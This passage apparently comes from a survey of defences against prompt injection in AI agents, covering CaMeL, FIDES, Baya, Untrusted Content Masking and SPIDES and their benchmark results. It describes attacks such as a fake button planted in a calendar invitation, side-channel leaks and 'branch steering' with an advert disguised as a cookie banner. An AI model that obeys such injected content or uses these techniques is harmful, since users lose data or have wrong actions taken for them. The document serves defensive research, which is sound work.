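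3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the value.
4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable, with tags that record where it came from. The planner never sees it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies, which are short functions that check the tags and allow or refuse the call.

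Suppose Ana receives Zenity's calendar invitation and asks a CaMeL agent to accept Tuesday's interview. The planner might write this program:

```
event = find_event(title="interview", day="Tuesday")
respond(event.id, answer="yes")
```

The fake button is in the event's description, which the program never uses. The planner also finishes before any code opens the calendar, so nothing in the invitation can add a step that opens a website or searches a folder.

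A slightly different program might have to use the description. If Ana had two interviews on Tuesday, for example, the quarantined model might read both descriptions to work out which one she meant. The attacker could then mislead the model into returning the wrong event, and Ana would accept the wrong interview. Her files would still be safe, because the program has no step that reads them.

### When the invitation contains the task

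Now suppose Ana asks the agent to follow the invitation's instructions for preparing for the meeting. The steps she wants are in the untrusted text, so the planner can't put them in the program.

The planner could offer a fixed list of actions, such as summarising an attachment, setting a reminder or blocking out travel time. The quarantined model would read the invitation and choose from the list. An attacker couldn't add actions but could trigger any already on the list, so they would have to be harmless in any combination.

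Otherwise, the agent can show Ana the requests in the invitation and let her put the ones she wants into a new request. This keeps her in control but leaves her with part of the work. If the planner reads the invitation instead, it can do everything Ana wanted, but the attacker can again dictate the steps.

Requests like this are also the most dangerous for an ordinary agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much they depend on outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where outside content determined the action. The rate was 63.9% where outside content supplied only details, such as the amount of a bill, and 43.3% where the user had specified everything.

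### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that only the planner determines which function calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

Planning before reading untrusted text doesn't make the values in the program's tool calls true. If Ana asks the agent to send her notes to the organiser, the program may take the organiser's address from the invitation, where an attacker can put his own. The policies exist for this case, and can refuse to send the notes because the address is tagged as coming from an outsider. But if Ana asks the agent to pay a bill, the amount has to come from the bill, and a policy that allows this also allows a false amount. The agent can also give a false summary without breaking any policy.

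*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names two other gaps. First, CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so an injection reaches the planner if Ana pastes the invitation into her request. Second, side channels can reveal private data through a program's behaviour. For example, if a program loads a web page only when Ana is free on Saturday, the page's owner can learn whether she is free.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

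AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Researchers test security by pairing the tasks with injected instructions to do something else.

In 2026 several research groups tested CaMeL on it again. *AutoDojo* compared ten defences on five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found CaMeL the most effective overall. It cut the success rate of the fixed attack to single digits. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks that a model had refined over six rounds succeeded 52.4% of the time. Rewording an attack shouldn't help against CaMeL if its policies are correct, because they check where a value came from.

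However, agents also completed fewer harmless tasks with CaMeL than with any other defence on four of the five models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but agents using it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), two agent models using CaMeL completed 38.0% and 40.4% of harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.2% and 0.4% of the time. With Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's use of its tools, they completed about twice as many tasks, but 11.5% and 5.4% of attacks succeeded.

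The lowest result comes from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. According to *ActGuard* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks there with either GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.67%. CaMeL also blocked every attack, but because it completed no tasks, this doesn't show that it can protect a working agent.

*SecureClaw*, *Kairos* and *ActGuard* each propose a rival defence, so their developers had little reason to tune CaMeL, whose results depend on preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and CaMeL's developers had to add it.

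### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older idea from computer security, in which data carries labels and code uses them to decide where the data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has two labels:

- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any one of them is.
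- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data. If Ana and Ben may read one file and Ana and Carla another, only Ana may read a summary of both, because {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Carla} = {Ana}.

Code checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows a message only if all its recipients have permission to read everything in it.

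CaMeL tags the values in a finished program. FIDES also labels the planner's own context, because its planner chooses one step at a time and receives some results between steps. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES puts the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can request the contents, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions from then on.

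Costa and colleagues give an example that is close to Ana's. A user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in variables.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers whether there is a meeting request. FIDES accepts only yes or no.
3. The planner looks at this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
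5. The planner creates the event with that variable, without seeing what is in it.

The planner has received some untrusted data, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. FIDES records the answer's type in the label, so a policy can restrict it less than free text. An attacker could still create an event with false details.

In the AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and a fixed attack. After removing cases the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed when there was no attack.

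| Setting | Undefended agent | Same agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding data helps because, with the policies alone, the agent's context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads an email, and the agent can do little afterwards. The middle columns show that FIDES completed more tasks than the policies alone, by about eight percentage points on average and 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. But with GPT-4o it was still about 34 points below the undefended agent. In many of the banking tasks it failed, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as Ana did with the invitation.

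Labelling was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Nobody can do that for attacks that don't exist yet. They also left out the restriction to short answers, so the results don't measure how well the meeting example works.

### Planning for a screen that the planner can't see

Each tool in AgentDojo has a fixed function, such as sending an email, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The next step often depends on the page that just opened, which the planner isn't allowed to see.

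Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another answers a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallback steps that a given run never used.

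The paper tests the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the automatically checked tasks. With it, the agent solved 31 of those 109 (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts. The paper's claim that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on the five-attempt figure. In everyday use, someone would have to recognise which attempt had worked and undo the effects of the others.

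The design is also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Programs usually contain a step for closing cookie banners, so an attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie banner. The quarantined model finds the false banner, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website. That website can't add steps to the program, but the remaining steps might run there, and the agent could type in something meant for the real site.

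CaMeL's policies can't easily prevent this, because a pair of screen coordinates doesn't show what a click will do. Foerster and colleagues left the policies out and tried two other checks. Comparing the screen with the page's markup stopped the attack when the advertisement was a plain image, but not when it had its own HTML. When independent models had to confirm each click, they either missed false banners or interfered with ordinary tasks.

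*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a related attack on the same system. The planner writes a program to upvote a certain forum post, and the attacker writes text meant to make the quarantined model return the position of a different post's downvote button. If the attack works, the system follows the original plan but clicks the wrong button.

### Turning a website into a set of functions

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that a plan needs a trusted mapping from browser operations to meaningful actions on the site. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such mappings by hand for the mock websites of WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. They represented each website as a list of documented functions, such as searching for a product. Where a site had no suitable function, as with voting on its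 forum, they wrote code that operates the page.

Their agent, Baya, writes a program from these descriptions and tests it on simulated responses without access to the website. Separate code then runs the program on the real site. If the program fails, Baya can revise it up to three times. An error message that repeats text from the page could carry an injection, so Baya passes back only error messages written by the trusted functions. This protection depends on those functions never quoting a page's content.

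Across three models, Baya succeeded on an average of 77.8% of 581 harmless tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent with access to the same functions and 55.1% for one that could use only the browser. Baya beat the better of these two agents by 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Chow and colleagues suggest that models do well when they can write one program using a short list of relevant functions.

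None of the 84 attacks in a second benchmark, WASP, influenced Baya's actions. The published rates for the ordinary agents, 16.2% with functions and 25.5% with only a browser, count every case in which an agent began to follow an injection. Those agents completed the attacker's goal in only one combination of model and website, at a rate of 5.6%. The test was too easy to show a difference in actual harm between the agents, so its result is a weaker reason to trust Baya than Baya's design.

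On average, Baya took 327 seconds and cost about $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the ordinary agent with functions. These figures exclude the work of preparing each website and keeping the functions up to date. Baya can't handle a request to do whatever an email says. An earlier analysis found no such task in WebArena, but Chow and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are often less well defined.

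### Hiding parts of the page

A browser agent can also keep choosing its actions one at a time if the system hides the untrusted parts of each page from it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes Untrusted Content Masking, which replaces those parts with labelled placeholders. The agent can query a quarantined model about the hidden content, but the answers can only be numbers, dates, yes or no, or choices from a list. On WebArena's GitLab site, this system completed 75.3% of the tasks, compared with 92.9% for Baya using the same main model, and both resisted all the WASP attacks there.

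Short answers can still be false, and when Zverev and colleagues ran the same test on Untrusted Content Masking as on SOPGuard, false answers let 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks succeed. Their own design, SPIDES, blocked every attack. It applies FIDES's labels to web pages and hides private as well as untrusted content. Its quarantined model can return free text, which stays hidden from the planner.

SPIDES applies different rules to actions on different websites. The user lists the sites they trust and has accounts only on those. On trusted sites, SPIDES treats every click, page load and form submission as consequential and asks the user for approval if untrusted data may have influenced it. On other sites, it also allows an action influenced by untrusted data if the destination is permitted to see everything the agent would send. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the 56 harmless tasks, depending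 on the model, with a simulated user who approved every harmless request.

SPIDES's confidentiality labels name websites, not people, so it can't always tell a permitted recipient from a forbidden one on the same site. The integrity check may still catch a leak to a forbidden recipient. If Ana asked SPIDES to prepare for the meeting by following the instructions in the invitation, the planner could read the invitation, but she would then have to approve every click on the sites where she has an account.
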